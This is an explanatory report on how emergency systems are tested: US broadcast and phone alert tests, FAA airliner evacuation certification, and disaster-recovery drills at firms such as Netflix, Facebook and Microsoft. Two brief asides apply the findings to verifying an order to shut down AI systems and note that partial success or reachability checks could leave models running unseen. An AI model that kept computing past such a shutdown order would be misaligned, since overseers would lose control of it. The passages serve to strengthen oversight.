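Stations already tested their equipment weekly and monthly, and FEMA regularly checked its links to the primary stations. But nobody had tested the system from end to end until 9 November 2011, when FEMA sent the live code reserved for presidential alerts.

The FCC received 16,731 reports, and in 82% of them the message had arrived. Among those reporting, 73% of cable systems and 83% of broadcasters received it. Three primary stations received the message but failed to broadcast it. A malfunction at the start of the relay also added a second set of the codes that open an alert. At many stations this garbled or muted the sound, or made the message repeat.

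Other faults came from how manufacturers and stations had programmed their equipment. FEMA used the location code for Washington, D.C., because no national code existed, and some equipment elsewhere rejected it. In Oregon, this cut off the alert at a Portland station that relayed it to other stations, and most of the state's stations could not broadcast the whole message. One manufacturer's equipment waited three minutes because the time code in the message read 2:03 p.m., while other makes ignored the time code and broadcast at once. Weekly tests used local codes, so they could not have revealed the problem with the Washington code.

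The test may also have caused a few failures that a real alert would not, because it lasted only 30 seconds and one company's equipment could not rebroadcast an alert shorter than 75 seconds. On the other hand, the FCC excused Alaska, where officials wanted to keep the channels free during a severe storm. That was sensible, but it left out a place where conditions were closer to those of a real emergency.

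The FCC concluded that the system was "basically sound", while FEMA's page *Emergency Alert System* describes the test as "not a pass or fail measure". Because the test had no pass mark, a figure much lower than 82% could also have supported the FCC's conclusion.

### Comparing tests that used the same route

FEMA ran further nationwide tests in 2016, 2017, 2018, 2019, 2021 and 2023. The FCC published the 2016 figures in its first findings. TV Tech's *Nationwide EAS Test Results Reveal Strong TV/Cable Participation* gives the 2018 figures and describes them as consistent with those from 2017. Communications Daily's *2021 US EAS Test an Improvement but Has PEP Issues* (2022) gives the 2019 and 2021 figures, and TV Tech's *Nationwide EAS Test Numbers Improve* gives those for 2023.

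| Test | Route | Received the message | Retransmitted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | Relay only | 82% | No national figure |
| 2016 | Both | 94% | 85% |
| 2018 | Both | 95.5% | 91.8% |
| 2019 | Relay only | 82.5% | 79.8% |
| 2021 | Relay only | 89.3% | 87.1% |
| 2023 | Both | 96.6% | 93.6% |

The Michigan Association of Broadcasters' *FCC* (2022) reports that FEMA used only the relay in 2021 to test whether the system could reach the public without the internet. The 2023 test was easier to pass because a station could receive the message by relay or over the internet. The FCC thought the internet version probably explained the rise from 87.1% to 93.6%, so the rise is weak evidence that stations had become better prepared.

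Tests that used the same routes are fairer to compare. Between the 2019 and 2021 tests, the share of stations that retransmitted the relayed message rose by about seven percentage points, and the number of primary stations with problems fell from 12 to seven. Between the 2018 and 2023 tests, in which stations could use both routes, the share rose by less than two points. The 2021 result also better indicates how stations would perform in a disaster that disables the internet, although there was no widespread power cut during that test.

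The alert code matters as well as the route. The 2018 test used a special test code instead of the presidential one. In 2013 the FCC had warned that a test with the special code could not show whether the system worked as designed, because under the rules then in force equipment did not handle the two codes the same way. The FCC later changed its rules on alert codes, according to CommLawBlog's *From 2011 nationwide test, lessons learned lead to system tweaks* (2015). Even so, a successful test with the special code is good evidence about a presidential alert only if every manufacturer's equipment treats the two codes alike, and in 2011 different makes interpreted the same message differently.

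### Old software and failures in the territories

In 2023, two of the 72 primary stations missed the internet version of the test message, one because its provider had an outage and the other because its connection was very slow. Neither received it over the air, although the relay should cover this kind of failure.

About 23% of the equipment, serving more than 4,500 stations and other companies, ran outdated software or no longer received regular updates. The Michigan Association of Broadcasters' *FCC Releases October 2023 National EAS Test Report* (2024) reports that fully updated equipment retransmitted the message 95% of the time, compared with 85% for equipment with unsupported software. Old software may not explain the whole gap, since owners who neglect updates may neglect other maintenance too. The FCC (2023) had announced the test date two months ahead, so the equipment was probably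 in better condition than usual.

Some US territories also did far worse than the national average. Only 20% of the stations that reported from the Northern Mariana Islands retransmitted the message, compared with 33.3% in Guam and 66.7% in American Samoa. The lowest figure for any state was 88.1%, in Wyoming, according to Radio World's *FCC Hopes to Fortify EAS in U.S. Territories*. The territories' percentages match one station in five, one in three and two in three, so they may be based on only a few reports. The FCC noted that a typhoon had struck Guam and the Northern Marianas that May. Storm damage might excuse the stations, but people in places with frequent typhoons particularly need warnings.

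### Stations that grade themselves

All these figures come from forms that stations and cable companies fill in about their own performance. The FCC treated each company's results as presumptively confidential and published only totals in its 2013 report, so a listener who heard nothing could not check what the station had reported. The broadcast is public, so the FCC could record a random sample of stations during a test and compare the recordings with the forms.

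Many stations do not file reports on the tests. The New York State Broadcasters Association gives participation rates of 75.3% in 2021 and 81.7% in 2023. The published success rates exclude stations that did not file, and there is some reason to think those stations do worse. In 2021 only 47.4% of low-power television stations filed, according to the Advanced Television Broadcasting Alliance. Of those that did, 72.4% retransmitted the message, 5.4 percentage points below the rate for television as a whole.

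The true success rate depends partly on how stations that filed no report performed. If the 87.1% success rate in 2021 covers everyone who filed, then about 66% of those expected to take part reported that they had retransmitted the message (0.753 × 0.871). That would be the true rate in the worst case, in which every non-filer failed. If non-filers did as well as the low-power television stations that filed, the rate would be about 83%. The worst case for 2023 is about 76%. The worst case is unlikely, because a station can broadcast an alert and forget to file a report, but the published rate is probably too high.

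The thousands of reports are also not independent trials, because one station's failure can spread to the stations that monitor it. In Kansas in 2021, one widely monitored station sent out the alert without sound. Of the 41 other stations that monitored it, 32 reported passing on the silent alert, according to Radio World.

### From stations to people

Before the 2023 results came in, FEMA said it would use the stations' reports to determine how much of the population the broadcast test had reached. But those reports count stations, and a household with every set switched off misses the broadcast even if all the stations succeed. Most households can receive several stations, so one station's failure may not matter to them. This overlap makes a 93.6% success rate more acceptable for a public warning than for an order to shut down AI systems, which at that rate would leave about one site in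 16 running.

Phone alerts come closer to reaching individuals. FEMA first tested them nationwide in 2018. Phone companies did not have to report whether the message had arrived, so the FCC relied partly on informal surveys that local agencies ran by email and on social media, according to Inside Towers' *First Nationwide WEA Test is Deemed Successful*. Multichannel News' *FCC Signals First Wireless Alert Test Was Success* reports that the FCC judged the test a success but also found inconsistent delivery, duplicate messages, and problems with the alert's sound and vibration.

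The FCC also identified problems for people with disabilities. A phone that displays the text without sound or vibration has technically received the alert, but a blind person may not know it is there, and a deaf person may need the vibration to notice it.

In 2021 FEMA sent the phone test only to people who had chosen to receive test messages, but 10.2% of survey respondents did not get it, according to a summary of the FCC's findings reposted by Evans (2022) in *FCC report on 2021 national wireless emergency alert test*. The 2023 test went to all compatible phones, and users could not opt out. New York City's emergency department then surveyed 1.18 million subscribers to its notification service. It received 1,405 replies, about one for every 840 subscribers, and 5.8% of respondents had not received the alert.

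That figure is a poor estimate for the whole city. People who subscribe to emergency notices may be unusually attentive, and people who had their phones off may not have realised there was anything to report. But those whose phones stayed silent while everyone else's sounded had more reason to complain. A random sample of residents, with follow-up calls to those who did not answer, would be more reliable.

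### What changed after each test

FEMA corrected the fault that had duplicated messages in 2011, and repaired or replaced the equipment at the three failed primary stations. It also added primary stations in Oregon and continued to test its network twice a week. The FCC did not adopt its changes to the alert codes and the reporting system until 2015, and the next nationwide test came almost five years after the first.

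After the 2019 test, FEMA began working with several states on monthly and weekly tests through the primary stations. State officials reported that stations had corrected the faults that caused the 2021 failures in New Jersey, Pennsylvania and Georgia.

Outdated software has been harder to eliminate. After the 2017 test, the FCC planned to work with manufacturers and state committees to encourage updates, according to the Texas Association of Broadcasters' *The FCC, FEMA Issue Positive Reports on 2017 Nationwide EAS Test*. Six years later, almost a quarter of the equipment was still out of date or no longer received regular updates. FCC staff then recommended rules requiring stations to install updates promptly and to plan for replacing unsupported equipment.

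In June 2026 the FCC ordered stations to strengthen their cybersecurity and proposed wider changes. The proposal would allow stations to run alert software instead of dedicated hardware. The National Association of Broadcasters argues that engineers could then install updates remotely, without taking equipment out of service. A universal identification number would help equipment block duplicate alerts, and stations would have to authenticate each alert before broadcasting it. Authentication would protect against false alerts, but future tests would need to check that equipment does not reject genuine ones. The introduction to the proposal does not list any change to the nationwide tests or to how stations report on themselves.

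The test on 17 November 2026 covered radio and television but not phones. A Department of Homeland Security official told CNN the same day that it had gone smoothly. Stations had 48 hours to file their first results and have until 4 January 2027 to file the details, according to the Massachusetts Broadcasters Association's *Public Safety and Homeland Security Bureau announces nationwide test* (2026). On the day of the 2023 test, FEMA's *National Emergency Alert Test Results* (2023) likewise reported that every participating phone company had received the alert and that the broadcast message had been "successfully processed". The FCC reported on the failures in Guam and the Northern Marianas almost nine months later.

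## Aircraft evacuation by demonstration or by calculation

Before a new type of airliner carries passengers, its manufacturer must show that everyone could leave a full cabin within 90 seconds. The manufacturer can run a full-scale demonstration, in which hundreds of volunteers slide out of a real aircraft in the dark and risk broken bones. Or it can use *certification by analysis*, which means calculating the evacuation time from earlier test data. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which approves aircraft designs in the United States, decides which kind of evidence to accept.

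### The 90-second rule

The FAA's *Emergency Evacuation Demonstrations* (2012), a guide for manufacturers, dates the requirement to 1965, when airlines had to start showing that they could empty a full aircraft in two minutes through half its exits. In 1967 the FAA gave manufacturers their own test, with a 90-second limit, and shortened the airlines' limit to match. The manufacturers' rule, section 25.803 of the Code of Federal Regulations (2013), covers aircraft that can seat more than 44 passengers and requires that the largest number of passengers the manufacturer wants approved, plus the crew, reach the ground within 90 seconds.

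*Appendix J to Part 25* of the Code of Federal Regulations sets the test conditions. The surroundings must be nearly dark, so that people rely on the aircraft's emergency lights. Only one exit from each pair may open, and nobody on board may know in advance which one. Bags, blankets and pillows lie in the aisles. At least 40% of the passengers must be female, at least 35% must be over 50, and at least 15% must be both. All must be in normal health. Three life-size dolls, carried by passengers, take the place of infants.

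The evacuation rule bans rehearsals, whereas Maryland's nuclear staff held two dress rehearsals before their graded exercise. The rule also excludes anyone who took part in a similar demonstration in the previous six months. According to the FAA's guide, FAA observers should stand at critical points inside the aircraft and outside each exit in use, and the manufacturer should supply more crew members than the test needs so that the FAA can choose among them. This makes it harder for the manufacturer to field a specially prepared team.

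If a manufacturer seeks approval for 440 passengers and only 420 get out within 90 seconds, the FAA may still approve a capacity of up to 420. A manufacturer that wants to try again should first find and correct the cause of the failure, and it must use different people in the new test.

### The Airbus A380 in Hamburg

In March 2006 Airbus put 853 volunteers and 20 crew aboard an A380, the world's largest passenger aircraft, in a darkened hangar in Hamburg. Everyone got out in 78 seconds. *Over in a Flash* (Rosenkrans, 2007) reports that a Lufthansa cabin crew of 18 directed the evacuation and that about 11 people left the aircraft every second. The 873 people used three slides from the upper deck and five from the lower (Rosenkrans, 2008, *Full-Scale Insights (Expanded Version)*), so each slide carried an average of 109 people.

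The European aviation authority supervised the test, and an FAA representative attended. Both agencies accepted the result and set the aircraft's maximum at 853 passengers, according to *A380 successful evacuation trial* (2006). The test showed that the design could meet the limit, but one success is little evidence of how reliably it would do so.

The test was harder than a real evacuation in the number of people aboard. Daly, a journalist who took part, wrote that no airline planned to carry anything close to 853 people, and that a typical load would be 450 to 550. But the choice of volunteers made it easier, because Airbus drew half from its own staff and half from local gyms. They met the quotas for age and sex, but a gym member over 50 is probably fitter than the average passenger of that age. Travelers United, a passengers' group, objects in *FAA Reauthorization Act of 2024 has 2 major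 problems in emergency evacuation* to using employees at all, because they have an interest in the aircraft passing. The rules bar the manufacturer's employees from sitting next to an exit, but not from taking part.

According to AviationPros, Airbus said one man broke his leg and 32 other people had minor injuries, including friction burns from the slides. The Los Angeles Times' *32 Hurt in Airbus Test Evacuation* puts the total at 32, including the broken leg. An Airbus spokesman said the number was in line with expectations for a trial of that size.

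### Injuries and the move towards analysis

Some tests have ended much worse. In October 1991 Douglas Aircraft tested its MD-11 in a dark hangar in Long Beach, California. Most of the 421 participants worked for Douglas, but the company had hired 54 outsiders for $49 each. The Los Angeles Times article *Long Beach Woman Paralyzed in Airplane Evacuation Drill* reports that one of them, Dorothy Myles, went down a slide headfirst and broke her neck, leaving her paralysed and dependent on a respirator. Two others went into hospital with broken ankles, and 44 people had less serious injuries.

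Myles sued, alleging that nobody had told her about 28 injuries in another test a few hours earlier. The Los Angeles Times (1993) reported that the industry had held roughly 1,000 such tests since the 1960s. Hundreds of people had been hurt in them, but the injuries at Douglas were the worst.

The FAA had begun to accept analysis in place of demonstrations long before this accident. From 1967 a manufacturer could use analysis for a new cabin layout or a change of up to 5% in capacity. In 1978 the FAA removed the 5% limit but required manufacturers to support the analysis with tests. A working group in the 1980s could not agree on when analysis should replace a demonstration, so the FAA made the decision itself.

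The injuries gave the FAA a stronger reason to go further. In January 1993 a working group of industry and other advisers produced a report on ways to protect participants. A later letter to the FAA enclosed draft guidance for safer tests and for wider use of analysis where enough test data already existed. Under its current guide, the FAA will consider analysis for any new or modified aircraft if suitable tests support it. Since 2004 manufacturers have also been allowed to inflate the slides before a demonstration begins, as long as they add the time needed to open the doors and inflate the slides.

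### How the calculation works

An analyst begins with measurements from earlier demonstrations, mainly taken from video. The first is the *preparation time* for each exit, which runs from the start signal until the first person reaches the ground. It includes the attendant's reaction, opening the door, inflating the slide, and any hesitation by the first person to jump. The second is the average interval between people after that. If *n* people use an exit, the last one reaches the ground after

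preparation time + (*n* − 1) × interval.

The formula uses *n* − 1 because the preparation time already covers the first person.

The FAA's guide gives figures for three doors from a demonstration of the Boeing 757-200. Suppose a manufacturer designs an aircraft with three pairs of exits that match those doors and wants approval for 220 passengers. The rule of one flight attendant for every 50 seats requires five attendants. Including them and two pilots, 227 people must leave through three doors, one from each pair.

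| Exit | People | Preparation time | Interval per person | Last person out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Front | 86 | 8.1 s | 0.847 s | 80.1 s |
| Middle | 80 | 11.8 s | 0.873 s | 80.8 s |
| Rear | 61 | 10.0 s | 1.154 s | 79.2 s |

Every exit finishes within 90 seconds. The guide also calls for a safety margin, which is the sum of the spare seconds at all the exits. The total should be at least nine seconds, and here it is about 30. A design with only three seconds to spare at each of three exits would therefore also pass. Alternatively, the analyst can leave out the margin and assume that the exits are slower than average.

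The result depends on how evenly people divide between the doors. If ten people assigned to the front door went to the rear door instead, the last of them would reach the ground after 90.8 seconds, and the design would fail. If everyone took 20% longer at the doors, evacuation through each of the three exits would take more than 93 seconds. If neither front door opened, evacuation through the other two exits would take about 123 seconds, even with the best possible split and no extra walking time.

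The manufacturer must therefore justify its assumptions as well as its arithmetic. It must show that the new doors and slides closely resemble those already tested, or test them separately. It must also cite a successful test in which attendants with similar duties, in a similar cabin, divided passengers between exits as the calculation assumes. If it leaves out relevant test data, it must explain why, and the FAA must agree. This makes it harder to base the average on only the best results.

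In some supporting tests, participants step onto a platform level with the door instead of using a slide. These tests can show whether attendants manage the crowd well, but not how fast people would use a slide. FAA researchers found that people tended to leave faster onto platforms than onto slides, according to the Flight Safety Foundation (1996). Paying participants for speed also had a strong effect, so measurements from two tests may differ even if the doors are identical.

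### The Boeing 787 and its attendants

The Boeing 787 never had a full-scale evacuation demonstration. In a letter to the head of the FAA, US senators Duckworth and Baldwin (2026) say the plane's certification relied on an analysis of earlier two-aisle aircraft. They object that the analysis did not account for today's passengers, and that several airlines may now fly such aircraft with fewer attendants than exit doors. One attendant could then have to manage two doors up to 19 feet apart.

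The airlines have met the rule of one attendant for every 50 seats. In June 2025 the FAA watched American Airlines complete evacuation demonstrations with seven attendants on a version of the 787 with eight exit doors. CBS News' *Sens. Duckworth, Baldwin call on FAA to study impact* reports that American still assigns eight to ten attendants to these flights, and wants the lower minimum in case someone falls ill. The FAA witnesses such airline tests, but its guide describes them as partial demonstrations of an airline's procedures, training and maintenance. Passing one doesn't show that seven attendants could empty a full cabin in 90 seconds, especially if one was injured.

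### The FAA's seat-spacing trials

In 2018 Congress told the FAA to examine whether smaller seats, narrower aisles and changes in the travelling public were slowing evacuations. The FAA's medical research institute ran trials in a cabin simulator from November 2019 to January 2020. According to the FAA, 718 people in 12 groups carried out up to four evacuations each, with different seat widths and *seat pitches*. Pitch is the distance between a point on one seat and the same point on the seat in front.

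The researchers expected queues to matter more than legroom. Someone who needs an extra second to stand up loses no time if the aisle is already full. AirlineGeeks' *FAA Seat Study Not Actionable* reports that, as expected, seat width and pitch did not affect how long the cabin took to empty, although larger people tended to leave more slowly. The researchers concluded that the seats then in use would not impede evacuation for 99% of Americans.

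All the participants were able-bodied adults under 60. FAA's *Aircraft Cabin Evacuation Standards* (2022), a letter to Congress, attributes this to regulatory and ethical standards for research on people, and calls the results "useful, but not necessarily definitive" for other populations. Each trial also involved only about 60 people, while the jets people usually fly on carry more than 100 (WRVO, 2024). A longer queue might have hidden the effect of seat size even more, but a larger cabin could also cause delays that a small group would not.

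The National Academies, which advise the US government on science, reviewed the trials in 2025. JDA Solutions' *CAMI’s gets Seat Safety advice from National Academies on width/pitch test*, an article by an aviation consultancy, quotes the Academies' conclusion that the 99% claim "is not supported by the design and results of the research project". National Academies' *Peer Review of the Federal Aviation Administration's Study* (2025) reports that 62 of the 775 people whom the researchers had recruited and measured said they could not sit in a seat with a pitch of 26 inches, two inches less than the tightest in airline service.

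The number of participants also makes the trials look larger than they were. People in the same queue delay one another, so the evacuation time measures the group rather than each person in it. Twelve groups did up to four runs each, so there were at most 48 evacuations. Participants could also learn from one run to the next, which the certification rules try to prevent.

### The 2020 audit and the overdue study

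The Department of Transportation's inspector general had already questioned how the FAA keeps its evacuation standards up to date. The DOT Office of Inspector General's *FAA’s Process for Updating Its Aircraft Evacuation Standards Lacks Data Collection* (2020) made two recommendations for better data collection and analysis, and the FAA agreed with both. PBS's *Government watchdog says FAA not prepared to update jet evacuation rules* (2020) reports the audit's finding that the FAA revised its standards mostly after accidents, most recently after one in 1991. The auditors also found too little research on passenger behavior, such as how many people take their bags with them.

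Congress returned to the subject in May 2024, when Section 365 of *Public Law 118–63* (2024) required the FAA to study evacuation with today's passengers, considering their age, size, abilities, languages, luggage and animals. The study was due by 16 May 2025, but a year later Senators Duckworth and Baldwin wrote that the FAA had still not finished it. Duckworth's office's *Duckworth-Baldwin Emergency Vacation of Aircraft Cabin (EVAC) Act in Senate FAA Reauthorization*, a summary of the Senate's version, also describes a committee that would include representatives of disabled and older people. The FAA would have to begin making rules only on the recommendations it considered appropriate.

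The FAA has taken smaller steps in the meantime. In July 2025, passengers slid out of a burning American Airlines aircraft in Denver carrying backpacks and large suitcases. That September, the FAA advised airlines to reconsider how they prepare for passengers evacuating with bags, according to AirlineGeeks' *FAA Tells Airlines to Reevaluate Evacuation Preparations* (2025). Bags slow people down and can damage the slides. The certification test includes bags only as obstacles already on the floor, and its rules do not require any passenger to stop and take one from an overhead bin.

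In June 2026 the FAA proposed changes to its design standards, which NATA describes in *FAA Proposes Updates to Transport Airplane Certification Standards* (2026). The changes would make ordinary rules of some evacuation requirements that the FAA has handled through exemptions, and would add provisions for private and low-occupancy aircraft. But the rules on who takes part in a demonstration had not changed by September 2026.

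### Certified times and real evacuations

In January 2024 Japan Airlines flight 516, an Airbus A350, collided with a coast guard plane on a runway in Tokyo. All 379 people on the airliner got out. CBS News reports that this took between 11 and 18 minutes, depending on the account. According to News 9 (2024), the 18 minutes are counted from the moment of impact, and the evacuation should "in theory" have taken 90 seconds.

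The two figures measure different things. In a certification test, the aircraft stands level on its wheels, one door in every pair works, and timing starts when the normal cabin lights go out, the crew's signal to begin. A figure measured from impact also includes the time the aircraft takes to stop and the crew takes to judge the damage and find safe exits. Smoke or fire may leave fewer usable exits than in the test. The A350's passengers could therefore have moved through each open door at the certified rate and still have taken many minutes to get out.

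A better comparison would use the same measurements as the calculation: when each exit became usable, how many people left through it, and when the first and last of them reached the ground. In 2025 Senator Duckworth's office asked the FAA for exact times for three evacuations that year, and for the number of passengers who were children, were older or disabled, or took bags. Those figures would help, but without times for each door they would not show whether a delay came from a slow crowd, a late start or a blocked exit.

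The FAA has long defended the 90-second test as a way to compare designs under the same conditions, not to predict how long an evacuation would take in an accident. AVweb's *FAA Rapped For Dated Evacuation Standards* reports that the agency responded to the 2020 audit by saying the auditors relied too heavily on benchmark standards that might not apply to a particular accident. This is a good answer to anyone who thinks flight 516 proved the A350's certification wrong.

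Critics reply that people read the 90-second limit as a promise. Duckworth told CBS News that Congress had acted after "more and more" evacuations failed to meet it. Sara Nelson, president of a flight attendants' union, argued in OPB's *FAA bill would force the agency to craft ‘real world’ rules* (2024) that an active emergency should not be the first test under realistic conditions.

The choice of participants matters even when an evacuation test is used only to compare aircraft designs and not to forecast the outcome of an accident, because the test still has to rank the designs correctly. If older passengers are slower by the same proportion at every exit, tests with fit adults will still identify the better design. But if older passengers hesitate much longer at a high upper-deck slide than at a low door, a design that relies on high slides could do well in the test and badly in an accident.

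Frail people cannot safely take part in a full-scale demonstration, but a calculation can include them if researchers measure their movements in safer conditions. ScienceAlert's *The Most Efficient Way to Evacuate a Plane, According to Science* describes a 2026 simulation of an Airbus A320 with up to 180 passengers and no usable exits over the wings. Across 27 combinations of passengers and seating, evacuation took between 141 and 218.5 seconds. The fastest case had the smallest share of passengers over 60, and they were spread evenly near the exits. These times do not show that the A320 would fail its certification test, which has different conditions, and their accuracy depends on the model's assumptions about how people move.

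By 2012 the FAA had not accepted any computer model as a substitute for a demonstration. The Royal Aeronautical Society's *Gone in 90 seconds* argues that regulators would need evidence that a model matches reality for each factor it includes. For a model that includes older and disabled passengers, that would require measurements of these groups, which both the certification tests and the FAA's seat trials left out.

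## Disaster-recovery tests and chaos engineering at technology firms

Large technology firms can test far more often than aircraft makers, who avoid full-scale evacuation tests where they can because people get hurt in them. Technology firms run each service on many machines, so engineers can switch off a working server without most users noticing. These tests are part of *disaster recovery*, the work of restoring computer services and data after a serious loss, such as a fire in a data centre or a faulty update.

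### Two targets, measured in hours

A firm usually sets two targets for each service. The *recovery time objective* is the longest it plans to be without the service. The *recovery point objective* is the longest period of data it is prepared to lose, counted back from the failure.

Suppose a payroll company sets a recovery time of four hours and a recovery point of one hour. Its database fails at 14:00, when the newest usable copy dates from 13:20, and engineers restore the service at 19:00. The company loses 40 minutes of data, so it meets its recovery point, but it misses its recovery time because the service was down for five hours. If the company starts the clock at 15:30, when a manager declares a disaster, the same recovery takes three and a half hours and passes. Copying the database every hour may not be enough to meet the one-hour recovery point. If each copy takes 20 minutes to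 finish, the company loses almost 80 minutes of data when the database fails just before a copy finishes.

Real outages can be just as hard to time. On 12 November 2026, a failure in Microsoft 365 cut off most users of Microsoft's email service, Exchange Online. Webmail returned to normal worldwide after about 22 hours, according to Office Watch's *Microsoft 365 outage* (2026). 365Fanatic's *Microsoft 365 outage 12 November 2026* (2026) gives the start as 16:20 UTC and the end of the impact as 16:10 the next day, almost 24 hours later. Microsoft declared the incident resolved 12 hours after that. Comparing the outage with a recovery target requires knowing which of these three moments counts as recovery.

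### Breaking things on purpose

Google holds a yearly company-wide exercise called DiRT (Disaster Recovery Testing), which lasts several days. The organisers invent a disaster, such as an earthquake that cuts off headquarters, and disable real systems to simulate its effects. Staff at other sites have to take over, so the exercise also tests contact lists, approvals and decisions. The organisers can stop a test that starts to harm users.

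Netflix went further by making failures routine. Its program Chaos Monkey switches off randomly chosen virtual machines in the live service during office hours, when engineers are there to respond. This gives engineers a strong reason to write software that survives the loss of any machine. But Chaos Monkey did not prepare Netflix for 24 December 2012, when a fault at Amazon, whose cloud Netflix uses, disabled the equipment that distributed traffic across a whole region. Netflix later began to practise moving all its traffic out of a region, in exercises called Chaos Kong. When an Amazon database service failed in one region in September 2015, Netflix reported only a brief disruption and credited those exercises. That is the company's own judgment, but few of the tests in other industries have been followed by a real event so close to the one they simulated.

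Netflix engineers turned the practice into a method, *chaos engineering*, which treats each test as an experiment. Suppose a video service wants to know whether people can still start films when its recommendation software fails. The engineers first choose a measure of normal behaviour that matters to customers, such as the number of films started in an hour. They then hypothesise that, without recommendations, people will see a standard list and start just as many films. They pick two random groups, each with 1% of users, and block the recommendation software for one group in the live service. To limit the damage, they set the experiment to stop automatically if the number of films started drops too far.

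At the end, the engineers compare the groups. Suppose the untouched group started 10,000 films and the other started 9,500. If people start films independently of one another, chance alone would seldom produce a gap above about 280, so the hypothesis is probably false. The engineers then repair the software and run the experiment again.

Chaos engineering tests the system that customers use, under real traffic, and a firm can repeat it cheaply. A firm that switches off machines every day can soon collect the 3,000 successes needed to claim that fewer than one machine failure in a thousand would interrupt the service. But that claim covers only single machines that fail on an ordinary day. Keeping an experiment small to limit the damage also restricts what the firm can learn from it. A fault that affects 1% of users adds almost nothing to the load on other servers, so it cannot show whether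 those servers would collapse if everyone's requests moved to them at once.

### Facebook's lost backbone

Facebook runs larger drills, called "storm" exercises, in which engineers take a service, a data centre or an entire region offline and watch how the rest of the system responds. The company had run these drills for a long time before 4 October 2021, when all its services became unreachable over the internet. The outage lasted about six hours, according to *How We Drained Every Backbone Router Simultaneously* (Richard, 2022), a talk for the company, by then renamed Meta.

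Facebook (2021) reported the next day that, during routine maintenance, someone had issued a command meant to assess the capacity of the *backbone*, the company's private fibre network between its data centres. The command instead disconnected the whole backbone. Facebook had a tool to audit such commands and block dangerous ones, but a bug stopped it from working.

A second safeguard then made things worse. Facebook's smaller sites ran *DNS servers*, which translate web names into the numerical addresses that computers use. If one of these servers lost contact with the data centres, it withdrew its address from the internet's routing system. That makes sense when a single site has a bad connection, because users can go to another. With the backbone down, every site withdrew at once. The servers were still running, but nobody outside could find them. A check on AI shutdown that only tested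 whether users could reach a model could likewise miss machines that were still computing.

Engineers could not reach the data centres remotely because both the normal network and the separate emergency network were down. Many of the internal tools they used to investigate outages also depended on the DNS servers, which were unreachable. Facebook had to send people to the sites, where locked buildings and routers designed to resist tampering slowed them down. The company argued that better day-to-day security was worth the slower recovery.

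Facebook's storm drills did help once the backbone was working again. Individual data centres had been drawing tens of megawatts less than usual, and a sudden return of traffic could have damaged electrical systems or caused new crashes. Grid operators face a similar danger when they reconnect customers after a blackout. Staff had practised adding load gradually in the drills, and they restored the services without another systemwide failure.

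Facebook acknowledged that it had never simulated the loss of its backbone. Its staff had practised losing one region, which leaves the other regions, the internal tools and remote access in place. A live drill without the backbone would have been risky, because engineers might have lost the connection they needed to end it. Facebook could still have tested parts of the problem safely by checking that the emergency network worked with the main one off, timing an engineer's journey from the gate to a router, and giving the audit tool a harmful command on an isolated copy of the network.

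Facebook explained the failure faster and in more detail than many firms do. But when Communications of the ACM asked about the audit tool, a spokesman said the company had nothing to add to its blog post. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how long the bug had existed, or whether anyone had ever tested the tool on a command it should have blocked.

### The failures of November 2026

Microsoft tested the software that failed in November 2026, but under the wrong conditions. In July it had begun installing a Windows change on its *gateway servers*, which pass users' connections to Exchange Online and other services. The change ran worldwide for more than three months without trouble, but under heavy load it could make servers seize up, especially newer ones with many processor cores. ABP Live's *Microsoft Reveals What Triggered 20-Hour Outlook, Teams, Microsoft 365 Outage* (2026) quotes the company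 as saying that its load tests missed the defect because of the traffic mix and the hardware in its laboratories.

Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026) lists three conditions that exposed the defect: maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to Exchange Online's gateways, and North American use was at its peak. It describes the combination as within normal operating limits. A test that included all three would therefore have needed only newer machines and the traffic of a busy day.

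The gateway had little margin. About 14% of its capacity was offline, so each remaining server had to carry about 16% more than usual even before the Teams traffic arrived. When servers began to freeze, an automatic system moved their connections to healthy ones, which then froze too. In under two hours, more than 80% had stopped responding, Office Watch reports. If all the traffic had shifted to the last fifth of the servers, each would have faced five times its normal load. A separate mechanism meant to stop the failure from spreading between regions also failed, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* (2026).

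The automatic rerouting was a recovery measure that works well when a few servers break for unrelated reasons. Here every server had the same defect, and rerouting supplied the load that triggered it. A test that switched off one server at random would have made the system look robust.

Recovery was slow for reasons that a drill could have revealed. Microsoft's usual tools for undoing a change did not help because the faulty change was months old. El Cronista's *Microsoft explains, step by step, how its major global outage happened* (2026) reports that engineers also had to take each server out of service, restart it, install the repair, restart it again and return it to the pool. Exchange Online was too large to switch to another gateway. No email was permanently lost, but the outage lasted almost 24 hours, the original limit on how long Microsoft keeps trying to deliver a message, and the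 company had to extend that limit to 48 hours.

The Indian Express' *A crazy perfect storm* reports that Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, conceded on television that "we should have done the testing before". The company plans to divide its gateways into smaller zones, so that a failure affects fewer users, and to change how Teams traffic moves when something breaks. According to 365Fanatic, some of the repairs will continue into 2027 and others have no date.

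The day after Microsoft's outage began, a disaster-recovery test caused an outage at Workday, which provides payroll and staff software to more than 11,500 organisations. International Business Times Australia's *Workday Down?* reports that the company's disaster-recovery services unexpectedly connected to live databases during the test and left some of the data inconsistent. Workday took parts of its service offline, and workers at some of its customers could not record their hours or check their pay. The test exposed a real fault, since a backup system should not be able to alter live data without anyone intending it. But a firm that fears this outcome has good reason to test less, or to test a copy without the connections most likely to cause trouble.

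Outsiders learned little about several other failures that week. In *Incidents in the news*, Hochstein (2026) collected what was known about nine incidents between 12 and 17 November. He found no description of what went wrong at the AI company Anthropic, United Airlines or the hotel group Marriott, and no public report from Workday. Microsoft's full preliminary report seemed to be available only to customers until someone posted a copy online.

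### What an auditor sees

Customers that cannot inspect a technology company themselves often ask for an auditor's report. In the United States this is commonly a *SOC 2* report, in which an accounting firm assesses the company's controls against criteria set by the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. A Type 1 report covers the design of the controls on a single date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period of months. Every SOC 2 report covers security, but the technology company decides whether to include availability, the category that requires tests of its recovery plan. The company also writes the system description that the auditor examines.

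ISO 22301 is an international standard for managing business continuity. To certify a firm, an auditor interviews staff and reads the firm's plans, its records of exercises and its analysis of which activities matter most. The auditor normally returns every year and repeats the full audit every three years. The certificate shows that the firm has a system for planning, exercising and correcting mistakes, but not that it can recover within a given time, such as four hours.

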